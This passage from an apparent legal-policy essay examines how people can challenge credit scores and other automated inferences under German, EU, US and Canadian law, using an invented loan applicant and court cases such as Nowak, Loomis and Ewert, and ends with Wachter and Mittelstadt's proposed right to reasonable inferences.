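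The invented loan formula shows what she could learn from this. The applicant starts at −1 and gets 2.0 points for income, −0.6 for her use of credit and −1.0 for her moves, for a total of −0.6. If the lender's computer had returned −1.6, she would know that something had gone wrong. The borrowers affected by Equifax's coding fault could not check their scores this way. She could also see that −1.0 for moves means two moves, and would realise that the lender had confused her with her namesake.

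Adding up the points would not show her whether each move should lower her score by half a point. To test that, she would need the repayment histories of many borrowers, which she doesn't have. A simpler score may also ignore facts that would have helped her. Hubrig calls the twelve criteria only supposedly transparent. Even a fully transparent SCHUFA score would not explain a refusal if the bank combined it with its own data or set an unusually high threshold.

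### Germany's new rules on scoring

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, uses the GDPR's exception for national laws. The version in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, allows companies to score people automatically if they leave out certain data:

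- age, sex and name;
- address data;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- personal data from the use of social networks;
- specially protected data, such as information about health.

The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to the forecast under a recognised statistical method. The data in SCHUFA's older system included date of birth, sex and number of addresses, so the list includes data used in ordinary credit scoring.

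A ban on an input can help someone who could not win a dispute about it. The section does not define address data, but if the term includes the number of moves, a German lender could not count the transferred employee's moves against her. Dropping them from the invented formula would get her the loan, though the lender would presumably recalculate its other weights too. The ban would equally help people who moved because they could not pay the rent. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to the lack of any exception for address data.

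The section also limits the use of unpaid debts. If a creditor relies on reminders, it must have sent at least two, and the debt may count only if the debtor has not disputed it. A disputed debt can still count if, for example, a court has confirmed it or the arrears entitle the creditor to end the contract at once. An American bureau, by contrast, may keep a disputed debt on file once the creditor has verified it.

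On request, whoever produces a score must disclose:

- the person's data and the criteria used;
- the relative weights of the criteria, and groups of criteria, that influence the score most;
- how informative her particular score is;
- the scores produced and who received them.

As worded, this duty applies even without a refusal. It could therefore give people in Germany much of the information that the federal judges made conditional on a refusal. But vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, took the view in *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, its statement on an earlier draft, that section 37a can apply only where a score decisively determines a decision about a contract. If courts read the final text the same way, applicants will again have to show what role the score played.

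### A review by the lender

Under Article 18 of the European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant for a consumer loan can ask for human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment, including the logic and effect of the automated processing, and let the applicant give her view. Understanding the score does not by itself get her application reconsidered, but she can also request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

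This right is much easier to invoke than the right to an explanation from a bureau, because the check only has to involve automated processing and the applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. It is also the first right so far that suits the transferred employee, since she can show her employer's letter to someone with the power to approve the loan. But the directive does not say how much weight the reviewer must give the letter, so a reviewer who reads it and then defers to the score may have met the requirements.

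The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros. It also covers loans under 200 euros, which is probably its most important innovation according to the Hamburg institute iff (2026). It does not cover mortgages, tenancies or ordinary phone contracts, so CK could not have used it to get her ten-euro contract reviewed.

EU states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. Germany missed the first deadline by months, and its parliamentary committee finished work on the bill only in April 2026, but the law still took effect on 20 November 2026. According to the Bundestag report, the directive generally does not allow states to set stricter or weaker consumer protection rules. The German rules are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell how often a review there changes a decision.

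### Whom should the applicant challenge?

Hubrig describes how banks in Germany used to refer people with poor scores to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. SCHUFA can no longer use this answer to avoid giving an explanation when its score was decisive, but applicants still have to work out which company can give them what they want.

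The Austrian case of June 2026 shows why a customer who isn't allowed to pay on invoice can't tell from the checkout page which calculation was responsible. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score with an outside bureau. It used such checks to decide whether customers could pay by instalments or on invoice. The company could also get credit information from a bureau in its own corporate group, and it ran internal scoring. Bad results from either kind of check could lead to an automatic refusal.

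Even an applicant who knows which company did what may need to deal with more than one of them. It is unclear whether any company has to change a score that it calculated properly from accurate records, and some courts, including the regional court in Landshut, Bavaria (LG Landshut, 2025), consider a score a value judgement that cannot be "incorrect".

| What the applicant wants | Whom she can ask | Main obstacle |
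|---|---|---|
| Correction of a false record | The bureau or the company that supplied the record | She has to know that the record is false |
| An explanation of the score | The bureau | She may have to link the score to a refusal |
| Another look at a refused consumer loan | The lender | The lender may not know how the bureau calculated the score |
| A different score from true records | Nobody clearly responsible | Courts may not accept that the score is wrong |

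A successful review by one lender also does not change the bureau's score. If a bank believes the transferred employee and approves her loan, the next bank will still receive the same low score, and she will have to show her letter again.

### Do the explanations help?

A bureau might meet its legal duties with an explanation that the applicant can't use. The vzbv argued that people must be able to trace the information back to their own specific behaviour, because otherwise they can't correct the data or assess the result. Huang and Grote object that counterfactual explanations may not mention the false record, and their objection also applies to the Court of Justice's suggestion.

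The table uses the invented loan case to compare the explanations. It shows what the applicant would learn from each if the moves attributed to her were a namesake's, if they were job transfers, or if the lender's computer had added up the points wrongly.

| Explanation she receives | Moves belong to a namesake | Moves were job transfers | Points added up wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |
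| "An income of 52,000 euros would have brought approval" | Nothing about the false record | Nothing about the moves | Nothing useful |
| "No recent moves would have brought approval" | The record is false | Her moves cost her the loan | Nothing useful |
| Her points for every factor, and the total | The record is false | How much her moves cost her | The total is wrong |

The critics are right about the vaguest explanations and about some specific ones. A list of points would be better than any of the short statements, although it is closer to the formula that the Court considered insufficient by itself. None of the four explanations would show the transferred employee that the penalty was wrong for her, but she could at least learn from two of them what to raise in a review.

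The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision effectively. A bureau has arguably not complied if its explanation leaves an applicant with no idea what to contest, and the Austrian judges found "equal weighting" insufficient. But enforcement can take a long time. CK won her final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice sent her case back to Vienna.

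## Have courts accepted that an inference about a person can be wrong?

An explanation can show an applicant why her score is low. If her records are accurate and she wants the score changed, she needs a court or regulator to accept that a conclusion drawn from accurate data can still be wrong. Data protection law lets people correct inaccurate data, but Europe's highest court in this area has mostly limited that right to the input data. One of the clearest successes so far in challenging an inference came under a Canadian prison statute.

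### An asylum file in the Netherlands

When somebody applied for asylum in the Netherlands, the case officer wrote an internal document called a minute to justify the decision. It gave details such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion, summarised the applicant's statements and documents, and ended with an analysis that applied the law to this information. The analysis could be a few sentences or several pages long. In detailed analyses, the officer also assessed whether the applicant's statements were credible.

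Until July 2009 the immigration minister gave the minute to any applicant who asked. The minister then began giving applicants only a summary of the personal data in it, because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officials had begun to write down less of their internal discussion. Three applicants, known as YS, M and S, went to court for the full document. The minister had refused YS a permit. M had received a permit without reasons and could not tell why the immigration service had not recognised him as a refugee.

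In the joined cases *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. In the Court's view, the analysis was information about how officials had applied the law to the applicant's situation, not about the applicant. The case arose under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but both laws define personal data in nearly the same way.

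The Court based its answer on the directive's purpose. EU Law Analysis (2014) explains that the directive was meant to let people check their data and correct errors, not to give them access to administrative documents. The Court added that an applicant could not use it to check the accuracy of a legal analysis or have it rectified. So YS could have corrected a wrong nationality in the minute, but not the conclusion that he did not qualify for asylum. To dispute that conclusion, he had to appeal the decision.

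Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), read this and later judgments as a deliberate limit. People control which data an organisation uses about them, but to contest how it evaluates that data, they have to rely on the law of the field concerned. Asylum law provides an appeal against a refusal, but a bank customer with a low score may have no comparable remedy.

The line between facts and analysis is also hard to draw. An officer's conclusion that an applicant is lying about where he grew up is a claim about the applicant, even under the heading "legal analysis". The European Commission and three governments had argued that an analysis based on someone's individual characteristics was personal data for this reason.

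Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the Court, used body weight to explain the distinction. A file could record a person's weight in kilograms or call her obese, and Sharpston did not rule out that such a label could be data. But she did not consider the reasoning behind the label to be data. On that view, a credit score might count as personal data even if the reasoning behind it did not.

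### An accountancy exam in Ireland

Three years later the Court took a broader view of evaluations. Peter Nowak had repeatedly failed an exam set by Ireland's institute of chartered accountants. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/16, Nowak*, he asked the institute for all the personal data it held about him, and it sent 17 items but not his exam script. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed with the institute that the script was not personal data, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

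In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Nowak's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Opinions and assessments can be personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. An examiner's comments easily meet this test because they describe what a candidate knows and can keep the candidate out of a profession. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, a candidate has, in principle, a right of access to both the answers and the comments.

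It is hard to see why an examiner's assessment is about the candidate while an official's assessment of an asylum claim is not about the applicant. The Court said that seeing the script served the candidate's privacy, whereas seeing the minute would have served access to administrative documents, but this describes the two results more than it explains why they differ.

Nowak won access, but the Court gave the right to rectification a narrow meaning. It reasoned that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose for which somebody collected it. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of that, and he can't correct it afterwards. The Court then gave three examples of real inaccuracies:

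- the examiners mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him;
- part of his script went missing, so that his answers were incomplete;
- the written comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

In the invented loan case, the namesake's moves resemble the mixed-up scripts, and a computer that adds up the points wrongly resembles a comment that misstates the examiner's evaluation. But none of the Court's examples covers an examiner who reads the right script carefully and marks it too harshly, which is the closest equivalent to the transferred employee's complaint. Under *Nowak*, an evaluation of a person is part of that person's data, and it is inaccurate if it fails to record what the evaluator concluded. The Court did not say that a wrong conclusion also makes it inaccurate.

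### Are credit scores opinions?

A Bavarian court went further in August 2025 and said that a credit score could not be incorrect. The claimant in LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025) had owed 1,311.33 euros on a phone contract and 755.77 euros on a car loan. He paid both debts late, the first almost four years after the creditor had obtained an enforceable order. He accepted that SCHUFA's entries about the debts were true. SCHUFA kept each entry for three years after he had paid, and his base score was 20.22 out of 100. He said the entries had cost him a car loan, a mortgage and a flat.

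He asked the court to order SCHUFA to delete the entries and recalculate his score without them. SCHUFA deleted both during the lawsuit, when the three years were up. The court then dismissed the rest of the claim. It held that scores are value judgments, which by their nature cannot be "incorrect", and cited a 2014 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It did not explain how that ruling, which is older than both the GDPR and *Nowak*, fits with either.

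The idea comes from free speech law. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the data protection authority of the neighbouring state, explains that the German constitution protects opinions whether or not they are rational, so courts and regulators generally cannot review them. A score mixes facts with evaluation, and the authority treats the whole as a value judgment.

This protection makes more sense for a shopkeeper's opinion that a customer is unreliable than for a score. LG Bayreuth (2025), another Bavarian regional court, described SCHUFA's scoring as a mass computer calculation with no human involvement. The base score is a factual claim about how often people in a certain group repay, and it can be false. SCHUFA could put someone in the wrong group, or overestimate how often the group defaults. Nobody can check in advance whether this particular person will repay, but that doesn't make the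 rest of the calculation an opinion.

The Landshut court's statement also seems too broad after *Nowak*. If the invented lender's computer added up the applicant's points wrongly, the stored score would misstate the lender's own evaluation, and she would have a good argument for rectification under *Nowak*. She would have no such argument if the Landshut judgment were taken literally.

German judges have sometimes looked at the method behind a rating. exali's *Scoring* reports a 2015 case in which a trader complained that a poor credit rating had no basis. Frankfurt's higher regional court said the credit bureau's method was neither especially mature nor scientifically recognised.

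The Landshut claimant appealed to Munich's higher regional court. On 21 January 2026, in OLG München's *Speicherfrist für Zahlungsstörungen* (2026), the judges announced that they unanimously intended to dismiss the appeal without a hearing, and gave him two weeks to respond. They reasoned that SCHUFA had been entitled to keep the entries for three years. The credit bureaus' code of conduct shortens this period to 18 months if, among other conditions, the debtor pays within 100 days of the creditor's report, which he had not done. The judges did not address whether a score can be incorrect, so their notice is weak support for the value-judgment theory.

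The same court, OLG München, did deal with rectification in a parallel case about a debt of 462.89 euros, which a man had paid almost six years after it arose. In August 2025 the court explained that he could not have his score corrected because he had no right to have the entry for the debt deleted. It added that an entry automatically drops out of the score once SCHUFA deletes it. The court dismissed his appeal in February 2026, in *Anspruch auf Löschung von Zahlungsstörungsdaten und Berichtigung von Score-Werten*.

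This reasoning is more modest than the Landshut court's, and easier to defend. It allows a score to change when its inputs change, but it does not help a person whose inputs are true and lawfully stored, because there is no entry she can have removed.

### Grades for exams that nobody sat

One European regulator has called an evaluation inaccurate. In 2020 the pandemic forced the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma for school leavers in many countries, to cancel its exams. It instead calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predictions and their schools' past results. Many students received lower grades than they had expected, and some feared losing their university places.

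That August, Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, notified the IB that it planned to order it to correct the grades. Datatilsynet reasoned from purpose, as the Court of Justice had in *Nowak*. A grade is supposed to show what a student has achieved. The results of earlier students at the same school are not her achievement, so a grade that partly depends on them is inaccurate as a statement about her. Datatilsynet also considered the method unfair.

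Datatilsynet objected to drawing a conclusion about one student from a school's history, even though nobody had mixed up the scripts and the schools' past results may all have been recorded correctly. The transferred employee likewise objects to predicting what will happen to her from what happened to other people who moved.

The notice was provisional and appears never to have become a binding order. On 17 August the IB announced a revised method that raised some grades and lowered none, so the students who benefited had less reason to keep contesting their grades. A regulator found the argument plausible, but the case set no precedent because no court decided whether the original grades had been inaccurate.

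England had a similar dispute in the same month. A-level exams, which largely decide university admission, were cancelled, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced them with a statistical model. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at the school would get each grade, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

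A student ranked twelfth out of twenty would get the grade the model had assigned to twelfth place. If few students at her school had done well in the past, she could miss a top grade however good her own work was. When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments.

Students could not appeal their grades directly and had to ask their schools to appeal for them. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. It could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to its current students, for example because a boys' school had begun to admit girls. But it could not appeal on the ground that a student deserved a better grade than the model gave her, or challenge the model itself.

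The ground about unrepresentative past results does let a school challenge the inference. The school accepts that the records are true and argues that they don't support the conclusion. But this ground applies to a whole school whose circumstances have changed, so it doesn't help one strong student at a school that is much the same as before.

Ministers had also promised appeals based on mock exam results, which would have let schools bring in evidence about individual students. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Two days later the government dropped the model and gave students the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. This fixed far more grades than individual appeals could have. But the government acted because of public protest, which left open whether the law would have required the change.

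### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from an interview and their criminal record. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

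Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how the tool had weighed his answers. He also objected to being judged by what other people had done and to having his sex taken into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that the report listed the questions and answers, which Loomis could check for mistakes along with his criminal record. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. The judge had not seen the method either, so the prosecution had not shared it with the judge while withholding it from the defence.

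The court's response on accuracy helps someone with a wrong conviction on file, but much less someone whose record is correct. Loomis could tell the judge that he had a job or a supportive family, but he couldn't know whether COMPAS had already counted those facts, or how much a given answer had raised his score.

The court recognised part of this problem. It cited a warning from Wisconsin's prison officials that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. It therefore allowed judges to use the scores only with restrictions. A score must not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and the report must warn the judge about the tool's limits, including that its method is secret, that its scores describe groups, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

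Loomis still lost, because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's own poor understanding of the tool was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warnings are an odd compromise because they tell a judge that a score may be unreliable, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. A judge who takes them seriously might ignore the score, but could equally keep using it as before.

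### The ratings of Houston's teachers

Teachers in Houston did better against another secret method. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a system run by the software company SAS, which estimated how much a teacher had added to her pupils' test results by comparing their actual progress with their predicted progress. The system divided this estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five levels, from well below average to well above. A teacher could lose her job over a low rating.

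The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017, a federal judge threw out one of their claims, that the ratings were too unreliable for the district to use. The relevant constitutional test requires only a rational connection between a public employer's method and a legitimate aim, so even a crude measure of teaching can pass.

But he allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial. A public employer in the United States that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected interest in her job must explain its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error. The Houston teachers could not show errors in their scores because SAS kept its equations and code secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and the teachers' expert failed to reproduce them despite seeing more of the code than any teacher could.

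The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that if an agency bases dismissals on a secret method that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep its method secret. This remedy avoids the conflict over trade secrets that has troubled many disputes over credit scores.

Mistakes were also hard to correct because the system rated teachers by comparing them with one another. Changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's ratings. The district had told teachers that this would be very costly. The judge compared the system to a house of cards. A teacher could therefore find a definite error in her data and still have no practical way to get her rating corrected.

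The case ended in a settlement that October, without any court finding that a rating was wrong. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers had no way to verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

### Risk tools and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, had spent more than 30 years in Canadian federal prisons. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess whether he was a psychopath and how likely he was to commit another violent or sexual offence. High scores can mean a stricter prison, less chance of parole and less access to programmes. Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, so nobody knew whether they worked for Indigenous people like him.

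He based his case on Canada's constitution, which protects liberty and equality, and on the Corrections and Conditional Release Act. The Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert on his statutory claim. Seven of the nine judges held that a test result is information about an offender, so the statute's duty of accuracy covers it. Because the prison service used the results to predict what Ewert would do, it had to take reasonable steps to make sure they were accurate for that purpose, not just add up the answers correctly and file the total.

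The service had known since at least 2000 that people doubted whether the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but kept using them without resolving those doubts. The majority found that this broke the statute. It also relied on a separate requirement in the Act that the service respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous prisoners.

The two dissenting judges read the duty as a rule about keeping good records and did not think it required the service to prove that its tests were valid. The statute gives their reading some support, because the same section lets a prisoner ask for a correction and, if the service refuses, have the request noted on the file. This is the usual procedure for disputed facts, and it suits a wrong date of birth better than a psychopathy score. But the majority gave more weight to the word "accurate", and a properly recorded score is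 of little use if it does not predict what it is supposed to predict.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims. To win them, he would have had to show that the tools had no rational connection to public safety, or that they actually overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The evidence showed only that the tools might be biased and that the service had not found out whether they were.

As a remedy, the Court declared that the service had broken its duty. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners and, if necessary, change or drop them. The Court did not lower Ewert's scores or reopen any decision about him.

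### What explains the different results?

The kind of inference does little to explain why some challenges succeed and others fail. COMPAS and the Canadian tools both forecast reoffending, but Loomis lost his challenge to COMPAS and Ewert won his challenge to the Canadian tools. Examiners' marks and IB grades both evaluate students, but Nowak could not have used data protection law to dispute a harsh mark, while Datatilsynet was ready to treat a whole set of IB grades as inaccurate. Ewert's win also conflicts with the Landshut court's assumption that forecasts and evaluations cannot be corrected.

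The body of law under which a claim is brought matters more. The two cases with several claims show this best, because within each case the inference and the evidence were the same for every claim and only the legal ground differed.

| Claim | What the claimants had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ewert, statutory duty of accuracy | The prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check its tools | Won |
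| Ewert, constitutional rights | The tools were irrational or actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk | Lost |
| Houston teachers, fair procedure | They had no meaningful way to find errors in their ratings | Allowed to go to trial, then settled |
| Houston teachers, unreliable method | No rational employer could use the ratings | Lost |
| Loomis, due process | The sentence rested on information that was inaccurate or that he could not check | Lost |
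| Landshut claimant, rectification | His score was incorrect | Lost |

The claimants won where the law let them challenge what the organisation had done, such as failing to test a tool or hiding how it worked, but lost where they had to prove that the inference or the method was wrong. The results depended partly on their evidence, but what they had to prove depended on the legal ground. Ewert would probably have had no better evidence if he had sued only under the constitution, and he would have lost.

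Loomis and the Houston teachers relied on the same constitutional guarantee of due process, with different results. The best explanation is that Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence and said the scores had made no difference to it, whereas a low rating could by itself end a teacher's career. The cases had also reached different stages, since the Houston judge only had to decide whether the teachers had enough evidence for a trial, while the Wisconsin court was reviewing a sentence already imposed. The Houston ruling is therefore a weaker precedent than its forceful language suggests.

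None of these claimants got a court to replace the inference with a better one. The successful ones forced an organisation to stop using a score or to study it. These outcomes help future prisoners and teachers at least as much as the person who sued, who may gain nothing if a study finds that the tool works.

Ewert's statutory argument is still promising for the transferred employee. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. This resembles the Canadian duty. If a European court read it the same way, she could ask whether the lender had ever checked that its penalty for moving holds for people whose employers transferred them, without having to prove that her own chance of repayment was 0.60 and not 0.35.

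She would face two obstacles. First, a court would have to accept that a score can be inaccurate. *Nowak* makes that easier to argue, but the Landshut judgment rejects it. Second, the court would have to decide how small a group a lender must check. Canada's prison service had known for years of doubts about the accuracy of its scores for a large, clearly defined group. A lender, by contrast, could say that it can't run a separate study for everyone who has an unusual reason for moving, and that nobody had warned it about job transfers until she complained.

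## What is the proposed right to reasonable inferences?

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, two researchers at the University of Oxford, proposed that the European Union add a right to reasonable inferences to its data protection law. Before drawing a risky inference about large numbers of people, an organisation would have to show that the inference was reasonable, and each person could then challenge it. By contrast, an applicant who relies on a duty of accuracy has to find out for herself what the lender failed to check.

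### "Economy class" personal data

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that most of the GDPR's rights are weaker for inferences than for the facts they are based on, which makes inferences "economy class" personal data.

| Right in the GDPR | How far it reaches inferences, on their reading |
|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | She can ask for a copy, but trade secrets and other people's privacy may limit what she gets |
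| Rectification (Article 16) | It works where there is a fact to check, such as her income bracket, but probably not for forecasts and assessments |
| Erasure (Article 17) | She can ask, but the organisation can often claim a legitimate interest in keeping the inference |
| Portability (Article 20), the right to take one's data to another company | It covers data she supplied or the company observed, but no inferences |
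| Objection (Article 21) | It always succeeds against direct marketing; elsewhere the organisation may have "compelling legitimate grounds", which the GDPR does not define |

They aren't troubled by the gap in the right to portability, because they see that right as a tool for competition between companies. They worry more that people won't know an inference exists. The GDPR requires an organisation to notify people when it collects data from them or obtains data about them from somebody else. An inference the company draws itself fits neither case. If the invented lender bought a score from a credit bureau, it would have to tell the applicant what categories of data it had obtained, but on this reading it would not have to notify her of a score it calculated itself.

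Some legal commentators think the money a company spent producing an inference should outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that nearly every company could make this argument, so accepting it would make the right to erasure meaningless. Even if a company does delete an inference, other companies that received it may still be using it.

The GDPR also lets people contest some fully automated decisions. But to win, a person has to show that the decision broke a rule, and few rules govern how private companies assess people. A person can point to a false record or unlawful discrimination, but the transferred employee has no evidence of either. The proposed right is meant to supply a rule for such cases.

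### Which inferences are high-risk?

The right would cover only high-risk inferences. An inference can qualify in either of two ways:

- it invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation, or is likely to do so in future;
- it is hard to verify, because it is a forecast or an opinion, and somebody uses it to make an important decision.

An important decision is one with legal effects or effects of similar weight, such as refusing a loan. It doesn't have to be fully automated, so a bank could not avoid the right by having an employee sign off on each refusal. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered requiring both conditions but thought this would exclude too much.

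The loan applicant's 0.35 qualifies in the second way. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, retells a well-known story that illustrates the first. The American retailer Target worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes, which her father saw before he knew she was pregnant. The inference was correct, so a right to correct it would not have helped her. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* makes a similar point about stalkers, who can use inferences to harm a victim who has disclosed nothing new.

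An organisation could still explore data and develop new methods without justifying them first, because it would need to try a method out to prove that it was reliable. The duty to justify would begin only when the organisation wanted to use a high-risk inference at scale.

### What would the lender have to justify?

The organisation would have to explain three things in advance:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
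2. why the inference is relevant to its purpose and acceptable for it;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The first requirement is partly meant to limit intrusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt would want a special justification for tracking someone's mouse movements or browsing, and the harm from using such data would have to be proportionate to the benefit. They also worry about counterintuitive data, such as the way a borrower clicks through a website. Few borrowers would guess that this might count against them, though most know that a missed payment will.

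Counting house moves is not very intrusive, because a lender needs an applicant's address anyway. But moves can be a proxy, or stand-in, for some other trait. Young people and tenants tend to move more often than older homeowners, so the penalty would affect them most. The lender would have to disclose any sensitive trait it knew moves were a proxy for, and explain why counting them was still acceptable. It might also have to explain why an applicant should lose points for a decision her employer made.

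A legislature can decide which data may be used to make predictions about people. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a German rule from 2010, no longer in force, that banned forecasts based solely on a person's address and required companies to tell people if they used addresses. Germany's new scoring rules exclude address data altogether.

This lender easily meets the second requirement, because a person's chance of repaying is clearly relevant to whether she should get a loan. The lender would find it harder to meet the requirement if it inferred from the same two moves that her relationship had broken down, and then showed her advertisements for expensive credit. The article's own example of an inference with a harmful purpose is detecting a gambling or alcohol addiction to target advertising.

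The third requirement calls for evidence. In the invented formula, each move lowers z by 0.5. This multiplies the odds of repayment (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying) by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. Suppose that before it adopted the formula, the lender had made loans to 1,000 people with the same income, card use and number of moves as the applicant. These figures are also invented:

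| Reason for moving | Borrowers | Predicted to repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job transfer | 100 | 35 | 60 |
| Anything else | 900 | 319 | 290 |
| All | 1,000 | 354 | 350 |

The lender could truthfully report that its formula was almost exactly right for people who had moved twice, even though the formula was badly wrong about those whose employers had transferred them. Whether the lender has shown its method to be reliable therefore depends on which groups it has to test, and the proposal does not specify them.

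### The challenge that follows

Once the lender has drawn the inference, the applicant could object that it was inaccurate or unreasonable and send in further information. If the inference concerned a checkable fact, such as whether she rents her home, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the lender would correct it, because both sides benefit from accurate data. They don't expect the same correction for forecasts. They want to preserve companies' freedom to decide whom they deal with, so a challenge would open a dialogue in which the applicant might change the lender's mind.

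The remedy is therefore modest. The transferred employee could send her employer's letter, and the lender could read it, point to the 350 repayments in 1,000, and refuse her again.

But she would have the lender's own justification, which most current law doesn't give her. If the lender had tested its formula only on movers as a whole, she could ask why it had never looked at job transfers separately. At present she would have to guess what the lender had tested. Before anyone complained, the lender would also have had to think about why people move, so it would have a harder time saying that nobody had warned it.

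### Who decides what is reasonable?

The organisation that wants to use an inference would first judge whether it is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't think the organisation should judge invasiveness and proportionality in isolation, and suggest making these judgements part of the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing, provided that outsiders can review them. Since the right would be part of data protection law, a dissatisfied loan applicant could presumably also complain to a data protection authority or go to court, which would then have to decide whether the lender's statistics were good enough.

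The article gives no error rate. According to a summary of the proposal for the Oxford Internet Institute, somebody still has to set standards of reliability, including minimum thresholds for testing before and after deployment, and the details will probably differ between sectors.

Choosing a numerical standard would be difficult even in one sector. A lender whose scores exactly match repayment rates still turns away some people who would have repaid. It would satisfy a rule that required this match, but it might break one that limited mistaken refusals.

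Small groups make it harder still. If the lender had seen only ten transferred borrowers and six had repaid, that would be weak evidence against the formula, because six or more would repay by chance about one time in ten even if transfers made no difference. The law would have to specify how much evidence obliges a lender to investigate.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) raised this difficulty eight years before the proposal. It replied to Paul Ohm, an American law professor who had suggested that the law might one day regulate inferences differently, and warned that a clear standard for which ones to allow would be hard to devise. The warning applies here because a lender could not be sure in advance that its justification would satisfy anyone. But vague standards are common in this field. US credit bureaus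 must follow "reasonable procedures", and Canada's prison service must take "all reasonable steps". Courts have worked out what such phrases require, though it took decades and the people who brought the cases often lost.

### Does the right protect groups?

Anti-discrimination law mostly protects groups that have suffered discrimination in the past, such as ethnic and religious minorities. Models also sort people into groups that have no such history, such as people who have recently moved house twice. According to O'Reilly's summary of a talk by Wachter, European anti-discrimination law will not cover these groups, and a right to reasonable inferences could help protect them.

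The advance justification could do so, because the lender would have to defend its penalty for everyone who moves. The individual challenge would do much less. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't think people should gain rights over a model just because a company has used it to assess them. They compare this to a patient, who gains no rights over the metric system when her doctor records her height in centimetres. So if the transferred employee won, the lender could approve her loan and keep the penalty for every other transferred employee.

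Some systems also affect people without identifying them. The article describes a shopping trolley that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it. Data protection law generally applies only when somebody can identify the person. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to give more weight to how an inference affects people, whether or not anyone can identify them. But it is hard to see how a shopper could use an individual right against the trolley when she may not notice that it has drawn any inference about her.

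### Trade secrets and free expression

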